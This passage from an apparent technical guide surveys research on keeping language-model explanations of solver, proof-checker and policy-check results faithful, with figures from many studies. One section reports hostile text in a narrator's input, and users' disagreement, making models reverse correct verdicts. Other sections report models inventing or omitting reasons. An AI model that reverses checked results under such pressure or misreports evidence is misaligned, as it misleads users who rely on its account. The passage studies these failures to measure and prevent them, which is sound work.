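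If the MUS had not included the profit requirement, the alternative would have broken the rules outright. If the solver had found no contradiction, the alternative would have been just as good as the recommended plan.

A language model may miss that an alternative is as good as the solver's answer. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a model why a degree plan did not put a programming course in semester 3. Its answer was that this would violate the timing of prerequisites, but semester 3 was equally good. The question was worded as if there were a reason, and the model produced one. The researchers' own method found no contradiction, so it produced no reasons.

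### Turning the reasons into sentences

The designs below differ in how much of the explanation a language model writes.

| Design | Supplied by the program | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Every sentence | Nothing |
| Labelled constraints | An English description of each relevant constraint | A reworded version of the descriptions |
| Rule-made fragments | A sentence for each fact | A short text that joins the sentences |
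| Ordered proof steps | One short derivation at a time | An explanation of each derivation |
| Free prose | The solver's output | The whole explanation |

Fixed templates, which can also back-translate a formula, leave the model no control over the wording. The sentences they produce are repetitive, and a list of 20 would not show how they fit together. For three payroll rules this hardly matters, and templates are the best choice.

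Labelled constraints give a model some freedom over the wording. In *TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), a course-scheduling system, every formula has a label describing it in English. A language model translates the student's question into logic, and the student confirms that the model has understood it. A solver-based program then selects the relevant formulas, and the model rewrites their labels as an explanation. Vasileiou and Yeoh judged all 100 explanations correct, compared with 44 or 49 when GPT-4 worked alone. The comparison does not show how much the labels contributed, because when working alone GPT-4 also had to work out which constraints mattered.

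*A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo, 2026) separates these two effects better. Both versions of its test used solver output about Sudoku puzzles. In one, a model received the raw facts and a description of what each type of fact meant. In the other, templates turned every fact into a sentence and the model only summarised the sentences. Seven experts compared 15 pairs of explanations without knowing which version was which. They rated 92% of the template-based explanations and 82% of the others as logically correct.

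However, the experts considered only 79% of the template-based explanations faithful to the solver's facts. An explanation can be true without being faithful. For example, "Contractors have no network accounts" may well be true at the officer's company, but nobody checked it. A model that starts from correct sentences can still add something while joining them.

A model can also leave out reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the constraints in an MUS, written as English sentences. Its explanations included 64% of the reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. These figures rose to 84% and 85% when the prompt also identified which constraints were connected. Explanations with fewer than five reasons were complete even without this information.

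Two constraints are connected if they share a variable. In the payroll formula, this gives a single chain:

(r) – (¬r∨f) – (¬f∨t) – (¬c∨¬t) – (c).

The chain is also a good order for the sentences: payroll access, Finance, vetting, contractors. There is always a path from the user's question to every reason, although it may branch, because an MUS can't be split into two groups that share no variables. If it could, each group would be satisfiable on its own, since it would be smaller than the MUS, and the two solutions together would satisfy the whole set, which is impossible.

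Step-by-step proofs work well for problems with many small conclusions. Pacheco and colleagues explain a Hitori puzzle one square at a time, starting with those that have short proofs. Each explained square becomes a known fact, which shortens later proofs. When the argument depends on the unshaded squares staying connected, the program draws a picture instead. For the puzzle with the 82,438-character proof, the proofs for individual squares averaged 159 characters.

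DeepSeek R1 sometimes explained even short proofs inaccurately. Two raters scored the correctness of its explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations of complex steps averaged at least 4.4, but those of simple steps averaged only 3.0 to 3.3. The model often reasoned too much about simple steps or described them imprecisely, and the sample explanations in its prompt were more like those for complex steps.

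In one of the paper's examples, the model's explanation contradicts itself. The proof supposes that a square is shaded and shows that two neighbouring squares would then both have to be shaded, which the rules forbid. In the model's explanation, one of those neighbours "must remain unshaded", but in the next line both are shaded. The conclusion is right and the proof is valid, but a reader cannot follow the explanation.

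Free prose gives the model the most room for such errors. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) includes a prompt with a proof from the theorem prover Prover9 and an instruction to write "flowing prose" that sometimes starts from the conclusion and sometimes from the premises. The prompt specifies the last line, "Therefore, the answer is: True", which nearly fixes the conclusion but doesn't constrain the reasons given for it. Its purpose was to translate proofs back into English, not to answer users.

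Style instructions may add errors to an explanation. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes EXPLINGO, a system that rewrites explanations of machine-learning predictions. Its developers found that the more style guidelines they gave the language model, the more likely it was to introduce mistakes. EXPLINGO does not use a solver, but its language model also has to reword a result without changing it.

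A system can translate free prose back into formal steps and check those, but this also rejects some correct explanations. *LeanSide* (2026) checks written proofs step by step in Lean. In a study with 137 proofs, it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct ones as containing an error. Controlling the sentences while the model writes them is easier than checking them afterwards.

### Tying each sentence to a checked item

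If every sentence has to point to something the system has checked, an invented reason has nothing to point to. For the payroll result, the program can prepare these sentences before it calls the narrator:

| Label | Sentence | Checked item |
|---|---|---|
| C | No contractor can read payroll files. | The checked verdict and the decoding rule |
| R1 | Anyone who can read payroll files is in Finance. | Clause (¬r∨f), in the MUS |
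| R2 | Everyone in Finance is vetted. | Clause (¬f∨t), in the MUS |
| R3 | Contractors are not vetted. | Clause (¬c∨¬t), in the MUS |

The model then writes only labels and connectives, such as "C. R1, and R2, but R3." The program rejects the draft if it contains an unknown label, omits a rule in the MUS, or includes words other than a few approved connectives. Otherwise, it replaces each label with the sentence it stands for. Each rule can also link to the passage it came from. *ORSMT* (2026), a system that checks optimisation models, returns the source text with each constraint involved in a conflict.

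*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen et al., 2023) introduced SymGen, a looser version of this method. The model writes ordinary text with placeholders for values in a table, and a program fills them in. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the placeholders referred to the right value. Readers could see where each value came from, which cut the time they needed to verify a text by 20%. But SymGen does not restrict the words between the placeholders, so those can be wrong. For example, both clauses of "Contractors are not vetted because everyone in Finance is vetted" are correct, but the second is not the reason for the first.

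The payroll system should therefore let the model use "and" and "but" freely, but use "so" only before a statement that the solver has confirmed. For example, to add that no contractor is in Finance, the model submits the clause (¬c∨¬f), and the solver tests whether the three rules allow someone to be both a contractor (c) and in Finance (f). They do not, because Finance staff are vetted and contractors are not. The statement therefore follows from the rules, and a template turns the clause into English. The model cannot submit the claim about short contracts, because the formula has no variable for the length of a contract.

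This test must leave out the query clauses (c) and (r). They contradict the rules, so if they were included, the solver would confirm anything the model proposed.

Not every step of the refutation needs its own sentence. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which studies how written geometry proofs correspond to formal ones, points out that a formal proof has to fill gaps that the written version leaves open. The two therefore cannot match exactly. A sensible requirement for a narrator is that each sentence matches a checked item and that the explanation includes every rule in the MUS.

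Numbers are easier to control than sentences. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model attaches an identifier to each number it takes from a data source. The program that displays the answer compares the number with the source and marks it as verified only if the two match under a stated policy, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place. A number without an identifier gets no mark. The model cannot forge the mark by writing "verified" or a tick, because the display program ignores such text.

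The workshop's profit of 11 could carry this mark, but the mark would cover only the number. The false sentence "The workshop will lose 11" could still have a tick beside the 11. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

### The scope

The scope determines how far the officer can rely on the conclusion. For the payroll question, the scope statement might read, "This answer applies the three access rules in the written policy. It does not cover what the file server permits." The program can print both sentences from its records, which include the list of rules and the glossary entry for r. If a model wrote the statement instead, it might omit an important limit or add a caveat nobody recorded.

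One way to control the explanation's scope is to decide in advance what each result will allow the system to claim. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) applies this to a scientific experiment. Before running it, the researchers wrote down the sentence each possible outcome would permit, so that the outcome would determine which one they used.

The same method works for solver results:

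| Checked result | Permitted statement |
|---|---|
| No contractor with access, but the rules allow contractors and payroll readers | "Under these three rules, no contractor can read payroll files." |
| The rules allow no contractors at all | "These rules exclude every contractor. Please check them before relying on an answer." |
| A witness with emergency access | "The rules allow a contractor to read payroll files, for example through emergency access." |

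The conclusion and its limits belong in the same sentence where possible, because readers may copy only the first line. A short phrase such as "under these three rules" then stays with the conclusion when the officer pastes it into an email.

A program can print only the limits that somebody has recorded. If the model left out emergency access, the scope will not mention it either. The officer is most likely to notice the omission by reading the list of reasons, where "Anyone who can read payroll files is in Finance" may remind them of the engineer who used emergency access last week.

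## Measuring whether the explanation is faithful

A language model that writes any part of an explanation will sometimes get it wrong. A developer can measure how often by giving the model many checked results and scoring its explanations against what the checker accepted. The conclusion, the reasons and the scope need separate scores, because a model can be reliable on one and poor on another.

### Building a test

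The test needs results that are certainly correct, so Huang and Deng built small SAT formulas whose verdicts they knew in advance. For a satisfiable formula, they picked an assignment and drew random clauses, skipping any that the assignment made false. For an unsatisfiable formula, they started with a few clauses that contradict one another and added random clauses about other variables. The formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, so a program could confirm each "unsatisfiable" verdict by trying all 256 or 1,024 assignments. Half the formulas were satisfiable, so a narrator that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

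A fixed answer format lets a program do most of the scoring. For the payroll question, the narrator might have to end with three lines that give its conclusion, the rules it used and the limits of the answer.

| Part | Test | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Does it match the decoded verdict? | "Yes, a contractor can" |
| Reasons: support | Does every stated reason match a rule in the formula? | "Contracts are too short" |
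| Reasons: completeness | Do the stated rules produce the verdict by themselves? | The rule about Finance is missing |
| Scope | Do the limits match the recorded ones? | "This covers the file server too" |

The solver can test whether an explanation is complete. Suppose the narrator writes, "No, because everyone in Finance is vetted and contractors are not." The program combines those two rules with the query and runs the solver, which returns "satisfiable". The witness is an unvetted contractor outside Finance who reads payroll files, so the explanation is missing a rule. To find unnecessary rules, the program removes one stated rule at a time, as in the search for a minimal unsatisfiable subset. These tests are fairer than comparing the explanation with a fixed list of reasons, because a result can have several minimal explanations.

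In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) applied such tests to a satellite schedule in which seven of ten image requests were impossible to fulfil. Explanations built from minimal unsatisfiable subsets cited 15 constraints, and all 15 passed. Khan also changed the cause each explanation gave, for example by adding storage, and solved the problem again. All seven requests then became possible.

For comparison, Khan wrote a program that used only the finished schedule. It gave an unnecessary reason for two of the seven requests. Three requests each had two causes, a missing radio contact for one type of satellite and too little storage on the other, and the program found only one of them each time. Fixing either cause would have been enough, so an operator relying on the program's explanation could have missed the easier fix. The study used a single small schedule and no language model, but its tests would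 work equally well on a language model's explanation.

A narrator can also score well without using the solver's verdict. Most people would guess that contractors cannot read payroll files, so a narrator that ignored the verdict would often be right. The test should therefore include pairs of cases with the same question and opposite verdicts, such as the payroll rules with and without emergency access, and a narrator should pass only if it gets both right.

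*DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, uses a related control. A language model used the same prompt template to explain 30 predictions from the trained system and 30 from a version with random settings. The two sets of explanations agreed very little, so the language model was evidently using the evidence it received. It may still have misreported that evidence, since inaccurate explanations can also change when the evidence does.

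Some test cases should have no checked answer, either because the solver timed out or because the checker rejected the certificate. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) benchmarks this situation. In each case a tool has already failed, and the model is scored on whether its report claims more than the evidence supports, such as "the tests pass" after the test program crashed. Models made far fewer unsupported claims when they had to follow a structured policy for reporting evidence.

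Finally, the test has to be large enough. If a narrator makes no errors in n independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a narrator with that rate has a 5% chance of making none. After 240 runs without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1.25%, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such runs. Repeating the same formula shows how much the text varies from run to run, but testing new formulas reveals more kinds of error.

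### Conclusions with neutral and hostile input

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each model received the question, the formula, the checked verdict and the decoding rule, so it only had to apply the rule and explain the result. With neutral input, four of the models never reversed a conclusion, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases.

The researchers then added hostile text to the narrator's input but kept the verdict correct. Across 480 runs, the narrator reversed 61% of the conclusions. A warning in the prompt cut this to 14%. In a separate test without hostile text, a user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand.

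| Model | Contradicted the verdict when the user disagreed | Reversed by hostile text | Reversed despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Timed out | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23% | 28% | 1% |

Hostile text most often misled gpt-oss-20B, the only model that never gave in to the user. Resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to another, and a developer has to test both on the model that the system will use.

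The answer still restated the correct verdict in 57% of the reversals without a warning and 53% of those with one. The warning made reversals rarer, but those that remained were about as hard to detect. Roughly 7% of all runs with a warning combined the right verdict with the wrong conclusion, and a program that checked only the restated verdict would have passed them. Hostile text written to defeat the warning reversed more conclusions, 43% with one version and 22% with another.

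A program that prints the conclusion would prevent all these reversals, but the model would still write the reasons, which Huang and Deng did not score. Their questions had only yes-or-no answers, so the results also do not show how often a model would misstate an optimal value or exaggerate a partial result.

The experiment included no frontier models, and no known study has repeated it on them. The rates for its five small models should therefore not be used to predict how faithful current frontier models are. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, with models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude. It presents 940 items in two versions, one confirming a claim and one opposing it, and counts the pairs in which a model is faithful to only one version. The difference between the versions was statistically significant for all 44 combinations of model and prompt.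 The items do not involve solver results, but the findings are a good reason to use paired cases when testing a larger narrator.

### Facts that the narrator adds

A language model may add claims to its explanation that no program supplied, such as "any other choice would have been riskier". *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) measures how reliable such additions are by grading them with a probabilistic model checker. This program takes a formal description of a system with random events and computes the exact probability of reaching a goal.

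Suppose a robot on ice can choose between two actions. Jumping reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise lands the robot in a hole. Walking reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so it can try again. If the robot keeps walking, it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. An explanation that recommends jumping because 0.8 is more than 0.5 is therefore wrong, even though it sounds reasonable. The model checker computes such values for every state and action, so a program can grade the language model's claims without a human judge.

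Gross and Spieker used seven environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a stock market and a dam. They asked models up to ten kinds of question about each, such as which action is best, which is worst, and whether a group of states contains a dead end. For each kind of question, they selected up to 20 cases they expected to be hard.

| Answers from | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
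| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random choice | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

The smallest model did worse than chance on these cases and about the same as chance, 55%, on randomly selected ones. The two larger models scored about the same on both sets, averaging about 85% and 71% on the random cases.

Scores varied widely between environments, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle and 98% on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, but only 59% on a job-scheduling task. Both puzzles are classics, so the model may have learned their solutions in training. A developer who tests a narrator only on familiar puzzles could therefore overestimate how well it will explain a company's own schedule.

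The models received a description of the environment but not the model checker's results, so the experiment measures what they can work out on their own, not how accurately they report values they are given. This ability matters only when a narrator adds its own statements to the checked ones, and errors in those additions accumulate. If each added fact has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an explanation with three such facts is entirely right only 61% of the time. A system that already has a model checker should use it to confirm each addition.

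Each model answered each question once, in a fixed format. Prose explanations could contain further errors. Gross and Spieker treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### A second model as reviewer

When no program can score the text, a second language model can review it. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues tested this on explanations of machine-learning predictions in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026). One model described technical output, such as a list of features and their influence scores, in prose, and a different model accepted or rejected the text. The researchers also judged every explanation themselves, so what each reviewer model missed can be calculated.

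| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong explanations blocked | Correct explanations rejected | Share of accepted explanations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-30B | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-R1-14B | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | gpt-oss-20B | 181 of 234 | 19 of 486 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | Qwen3-30B | 183 of 234 | 80 of 486 | 11.2% |
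| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20B | 170 of 188 | 30 of 271 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-14B | 4 of 188 | 3 of 271 | 40.7% |

With the best pair, review reduced the share of wrong explanations from 22.2% to 3.6%. This pair blocked 182 wrong explanations, though the paper's text gives the number as 164. The lower figure appears to come from subtracting all 45 of the reviewer's mistakes from the 209 wrong explanations, although 18 of those mistakes were rejections of correct explanations.

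DeepSeek-R1-14B was almost useless as a reviewer. It approved 200 of gpt-oss-20B's 209 wrong explanations, and its judgements were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 77.8% if it had accepted every explanation. A system with this reviewer could truthfully tell users that a second model had approved each explanation, but the approval would be almost no evidence that the explanation was right.

Mermigkis and colleagues also sent rejected explanations back to the writer with the reviewer's objections, for up to ten rounds. In a test with 65 wrong explanations, three of the four pairs each reached an accepted version for 63, and the fourth did for 64. The process therefore usually ends, but this doesn't show that the final text is right, because the reviewer that raised the objections also decided when the writer had met them.

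A reviewer with a blind spot will accept the first version whose only errors fall within it. Suppose each rewrite is wrong with probability p, independently of the earlier ones. The best reviewer in the table passed about 13% of wrong explanations and 97.5% of correct ones, so the share of finally accepted explanations that are wrong would be

0.13p / (0.13p + 0.975(1 − p)).

This is 3.6% when 22% of the drafts are wrong (p = 0.22), and about 35% when the result is so difficult that 80% are wrong. Useful objections would lower p with each round, but only by fixing errors that the reviewer can see.

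Review may not help if the writer and the reviewer have the same weakness. For example, both might accept a plausible reason, such as contractors having short contracts, without checking it. Mermigkis and colleagues always paired different models to reduce this risk. Hostile text could also mislead both models if both receive it, so the payroll reviewer should receive only the explanation and the checked items, not outside documents.

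Tests with planted errors can make a reviewer look better than it is. Mermigkis and colleagues altered correct explanations by swapping features, reversing relationships or leaving something out. Qwen3-30B judged all of these correctly, although it had missed 13% of the errors that gpt-oss-20B made naturally. Removing the 15 main review instructions lowered accuracy on the planted errors from 100% to 93.3% for Qwen3-30B and from 40% to 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1-14B.

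An ordinary program can do part of the review. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature that an explanation mentions, with its rank, its value and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A program then compares these entries with the original data. The model can make mistakes in the extraction, but how plausible the explanation sounds does not affect the comparison. For the payroll question, the extracted list needs an entry for claims that match no rule. Otherwise the program would ignore the invented reason about short contracts, because it would have nothing to compare it with.

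A simple comparison can find serious errors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters the four factors that had most influenced a credit score, each marked as raising or lowering the risk. They then checked whether each factor in the explanation was on the list and had the right direction. In one audited case, the model reversed three of the four directions, even though the prompt had restricted it to the supplied data. A single case from a very small model doesn't establish an error rate, but directions are worth checking because a reversed one reads as smoothly as a correct one.

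### Optimisation results and formal proofs

For optimisation results, Lera-Leri and colleagues measured completeness on 65 questions about degree plans and 65 about project schedules. GPT-4o left out fewer of the solver's reasons when the prompt showed how they were connected instead of only listing them. In one example, a student asks why a programming course is not in semester 4, and the solver finds eight reasons. The explanation written from the list mentions three of them. It also says vaguely that university rules "may restrict" when students can take certain subjects, in place of three definite facts the solver had given about which subjects and which semesters. The explanation written from the connected reasons includes all eight.

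This score counts omissions but not additions, so an explanation that listed all eight reasons and a made-up ninth would still score 100%. A complete explanation can also be hard to read. By a standard formula based on sentence length and long words, reading the explanations of degree plans required about 21 years of formal education, which is more than most students choosing courses have had. Showing the connections did not change this figure, although it made the explanations of project schedules slightly easier to read.

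Restating a formal statement in words appears to be much easier than explaining why a formal proof failed. *AIProver* (2026), which mainly concerns translation into formal language, gives a reason. A formal statement contains every assumption, so the model only has to express what is already there. The usual errors are omissions and small shifts in meaning, which a judge can find by comparing the restatement with the formal statement.

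*LeanSide* supports this with measurements from a university course in linear algebra. The system translated students' proofs into Lean, checked each step, and described the result in English. The model that wrote the descriptions received only the Lean code and any error message, so it could not copy the student's wording. Experts examined 1,155 steps that they could classify as correct or incorrect. The system's version did not match what the student had meant in 40 of them, nearly always because of an error in the translation into Lean. The translation back into English was wrong in only four, and in three of those the translation into Lean was wrong too.

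Explanations of failures were much worse.

| Message to the student | Judged to explain the problem accurately and understandably |
|---|---|
| Why a particular step failed | 61 of 97 (63%) |
| Why a proof with valid steps was incomplete | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| A hint for the next step | 11 of 13 (85%) |

Many of the poor messages described the error Lean reported correctly but at the wrong level of detail. A student would write a single claim, and Lean would report a problem with a small technical condition inside it. Such a message is faithful to Lean's output but does not tell the student what is wrong with the proof. The hints did better because the system based them on a prepared library of steps that matched the course's marking scheme. Hints and messages about incomplete proofs were rare, so their percentages are rough.

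The students judged the descriptions fairly well, agreeing with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. But they had written the proofs and knew what each step was supposed to mean. They also tended to look closely at steps with error messages and often left checking the approved ones until they were ready to submit, so an unfaithful description could go unnoticed for several rounds.

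## Judging a complete system and telling users what was checked

Developers can measure the formalisation, the check and the narration separately, but the security officer needs to know how often the final answer is wrong. If all three steps work, the conclusion is right, so a wrong conclusion requires at least one of them to fail. Its probability is therefore at most the sum of theirs:

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ P(formalisation fails) + P(check fails) + P(narration fails).

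This holds even if the failures are related, for example because a confusing question causes errors in both translations.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose, for illustration, that the formalisation is wrong for 5% of questions, roughly the rate Bai and colleagues found in translated research papers. Suppose also that the checker accepts a wrong verdict once in a million times, and that the narrator reverses 1.7% of conclusions, as the worst of Huang and Deng's five models did with neutral input. These figures are not measurements of a payroll system.

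| System | Formalisation | Check | Narration | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the conclusion | 5% | 0.0001% | 1.7% | 6.7001% |
| A program prints the conclusion | 5% | 0.0001% | 0 | 5.0001% |
| The same, with a checker 1,000 times better | 5% | 0.0000001% | 0 | 5.0000001% |

Over 100,000 questions, the second system would get up to 5,000 conclusions wrong because of the formalisation and, on average, 0.1 because of the checker, so users would not notice the better checker.

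The true error rate may be below the limit, because a wrong formula can still produce the right verdict and two errors can cancel. The rate can also be far higher than 6.7% if the assumptions are wrong. With hostile text in the narrator's input, Huang and Deng's models reversed 61% of conclusions, which would raise the limit for the first system to 66%. Printing the conclusion would bring the limit back to 5%. This sum leaves out errors in the reasons below the conclusion, which need their own error rate.

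Since the formalisation accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, an extra check helps most there. Suppose the system adds back-translation and withholds every answer it flags. If back-translation has an 80% chance of catching any given formalisation error, wrong formulas remain for 5% × 0.2 = 1% of questions. But half of the errors may be blind spots that the back-translating model shares with the model that wrote the formula. It then catches none of those and 80% of the others, which leaves

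2.5% + 2.5% × 0.2 = 3%.

A second back-translation of the same quality would cut the 1% to 0.2%, but if it had the same blind spots, it would cut the 3% only to 2.6%. Testing on planted errors may not reveal which case applies, because the developer may not think to plant the errors that both models miss.

*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, includes a human audit for this reason. In one test, auditors remove a constraint and examine the cases the formula then newly permits. If the source text also permits such a case, the constraint was too strict.

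Removing (¬r∨f) from the payroll formula newly permits someone outside Finance to read payroll. The written rules forbid this, but the officer may recognise this person as the engineer with emergency access. The solver finds the case from a single formula, so nobody has to think of it beforehand or write a second version of the formula.

### When a better checker matters

The calculation above assumes a new formalisation for every question. In many industrial uses, the rules stay the same and experts audit them once. Suppose a railway uses a solver to test a million proposed timetables against fixed safety rules. A solver that is wrong about one timetable in 10,000 makes about 100 errors, and a checker that misses one in a million errors would almost certainly catch them all. If the rules are right, the solver and its checker are the main source of risk. But if the rules contain a mistake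 that the audit missed, that mistake affects all million timetables.

Average error rates also mean little when someone is trying to fool the checker, as the false Collatz proof showed. A one-in-a-million risk may be too high when a single error is very expensive, such as a flaw in a chip that a factory has already mass-produced.

A sound check also makes wrong answers easier to investigate, because the fault must lie in the formalisation or the narration. Huang and Deng conclude that rechecking a checked verdict by hand adds nothing, and they recommend that human reviewers spend their time on the formalisation instead.

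### A product that tests answers against a policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system that uses similar parts in a different order. Its Automated Reasoning checks belong to Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into variables and if-then rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps for testing a chatbot's answer:

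1. Several language models independently translate the question and the answer into premises, which are facts about the case, and claims.
2. An SMT solver tests whether the rules and the premises together imply each claim.

In the payroll design, the solver finds the answer and a language model reports it, whereas in the AWS design, a language model answers first and the solver checks its answer. The text that passes the check goes to the user unchanged, so no later explanation can reverse the conclusion. But the system has to translate that text into logic to check it, and a translation error can cause it to approve a wrong answer.

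To test "A contractor cannot read payroll files", the solver would combine the three rules with the premise (c) and the opposite of the claim, (r). These are the original five clauses, which are unsatisfiable, so the claim follows from the rules.

| Result | Meaning | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | "A contractor cannot", under the three original rules |
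| Invalid | They imply the opposite | "A contractor can", under the same rules |
| Satisfiable | They imply neither | "A contractor cannot", once the rules include emergency access |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | Any claim about a contractor, once the rules include "everyone is vetted" |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the models agree on a translation | One model takes "can read" to mean permission, another to mean access on the server |

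Two further results cover text that is too complex and text that the models cannot express in the policy's variables.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the paper on the product by An, Bayless and colleagues on the AWS team, gives an example where the solver helps. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax brings their total to $35.75. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no.

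The rules also let visitors buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, although using them reduces the senior discount to 25%. With 15 credits, the visit costs $35.34. The system therefore returns "satisfiable", with one case where the senior gets in and one where the senior does not. Two Claude models from 2025 had judged the chatbot's answer correct.

### What the accuracy figure covers

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". The paper reports a similar figure for a measure it calls soundness, which differs from the soundness of a checker:

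soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

An and colleagues tested 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each. About a third of the answers were wrong, mostly because the researchers had altered correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes-or-no answer. Nobody had reviewed the rules the system extracted from the documents.

| System's decision | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
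|---|---|---|
| Approved as valid | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. But the system approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It approved 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. As An and colleagues acknowledge, a system can score higher on their measure by approving fewer answers, and one that approved nothing would score 100%.

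They chose the measure because a company whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often a conversation will end in a wrong approval. But a user looking at an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which also depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. If one answer in ten were wrong instead of one in three, and the other rates stayed the same, only about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong.

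Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same answers without a solver, approved 622 correct ones and 49 wrong ones. The solver-based AWS system's approvals were only slightly more reliable in this test, with 5.6% wrong compared with 7.3% for Claude, and Claude approved more than three times as many correct answers. Newer models could change both results.

The test also provides evidence of shared errors. With a single translation, the system wrongly approved 27 answers. When three models had to agree, it still wrongly approved 10. If the models had made independent errors at the original rate, they would probably not have agreed on any wrong approvals. Some of the 10 errors may come from the extracted rules, which all three translations depend on. Requiring agreement also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

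Human review of the rules helped in a small study of Ryanair's refund policy. Of 62 test answers, the system approved 11 correct and 2 wrong ones before the review, and 20 correct and none wrong afterwards. With only 20 approvals, the true error rate could still be about 14%. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while revising the rules.

The review took several person-hours. One recurring error was to miss an exception in another section of the document, like the emergency access missing from the payroll rules. If the system had extracted both the general rule and the exception, it could flag the case as "impossible" because the two contradicted each other, but if it had missed the exception altogether, there was no contradiction to find.

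The startup guide *Prove It, Part 3* (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) promises that teams can go from a document to production in 30 minutes. That leaves little time for a review like the one in the Ryanair study.

### What the customer has to confirm

A "valid" result means the claim follows from the rules and the premises, so the customer has to make sure both are true. To help customers check the rules, AWS generates a report that links each rule to statements in the source document and scores how completely and accurately the policy covers the text. The premises may come from the user, so if an employee incorrectly claims to work full-time, the system can correctly confirm that a full-time employee is eligible for leave.

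The customer also writes or edits the variable descriptions, which AWS considers the most important factor in translation accuracy. For a variable that counts months of employment, a good description includes an instruction to convert "2 years" to 24. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends testing the rules first, with system-generated scenarios, and then the translation, with realistic questions and answers.

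Part of an answer may remain unchecked. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The system lists text it could not translate, but the application has to read that list.

Sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* combines several results by choosing the most serious one, and it ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid". An answer with one confirmed claim and one untranslated claim therefore counts as "valid" overall. The payroll answer that blames short contracts would probably pass this way, because its conclusion is right and the rules have no variable for contract length.

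Certain types of request are checked only if the developer marks the text for checking. If the developer forgets, the chatbot still answers without an error, and the only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero. The check only reports its findings, so the customer's application has to show, rewrite or withhold the answer. The checks also don't protect against hostile instructions in the text. AWS offers a separate filter for those.

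The application can send a rejected answer back to the language model with the solver's findings and test the new version. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of answers the system approved from 9% to 46%. The measure of success in that test was the system's own approval. An and colleagues also tried 14 questions that the source documents do not answer. After up to ten rewrites, the AWS system wrongly approved an answer to one of them, while four language-model judges each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

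The AWS startup guide presents it as an advantage that users never see this loop, which it says takes milliseconds. An and colleagues report that each validation takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### How people respond to labels and explanations

An accurate notice can still mislead people who read too much into it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a medicine dose. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and it had either no indicator or one of five kinds of confidence or source indicator. Each person rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

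| Participants who saw a confidence indicator | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
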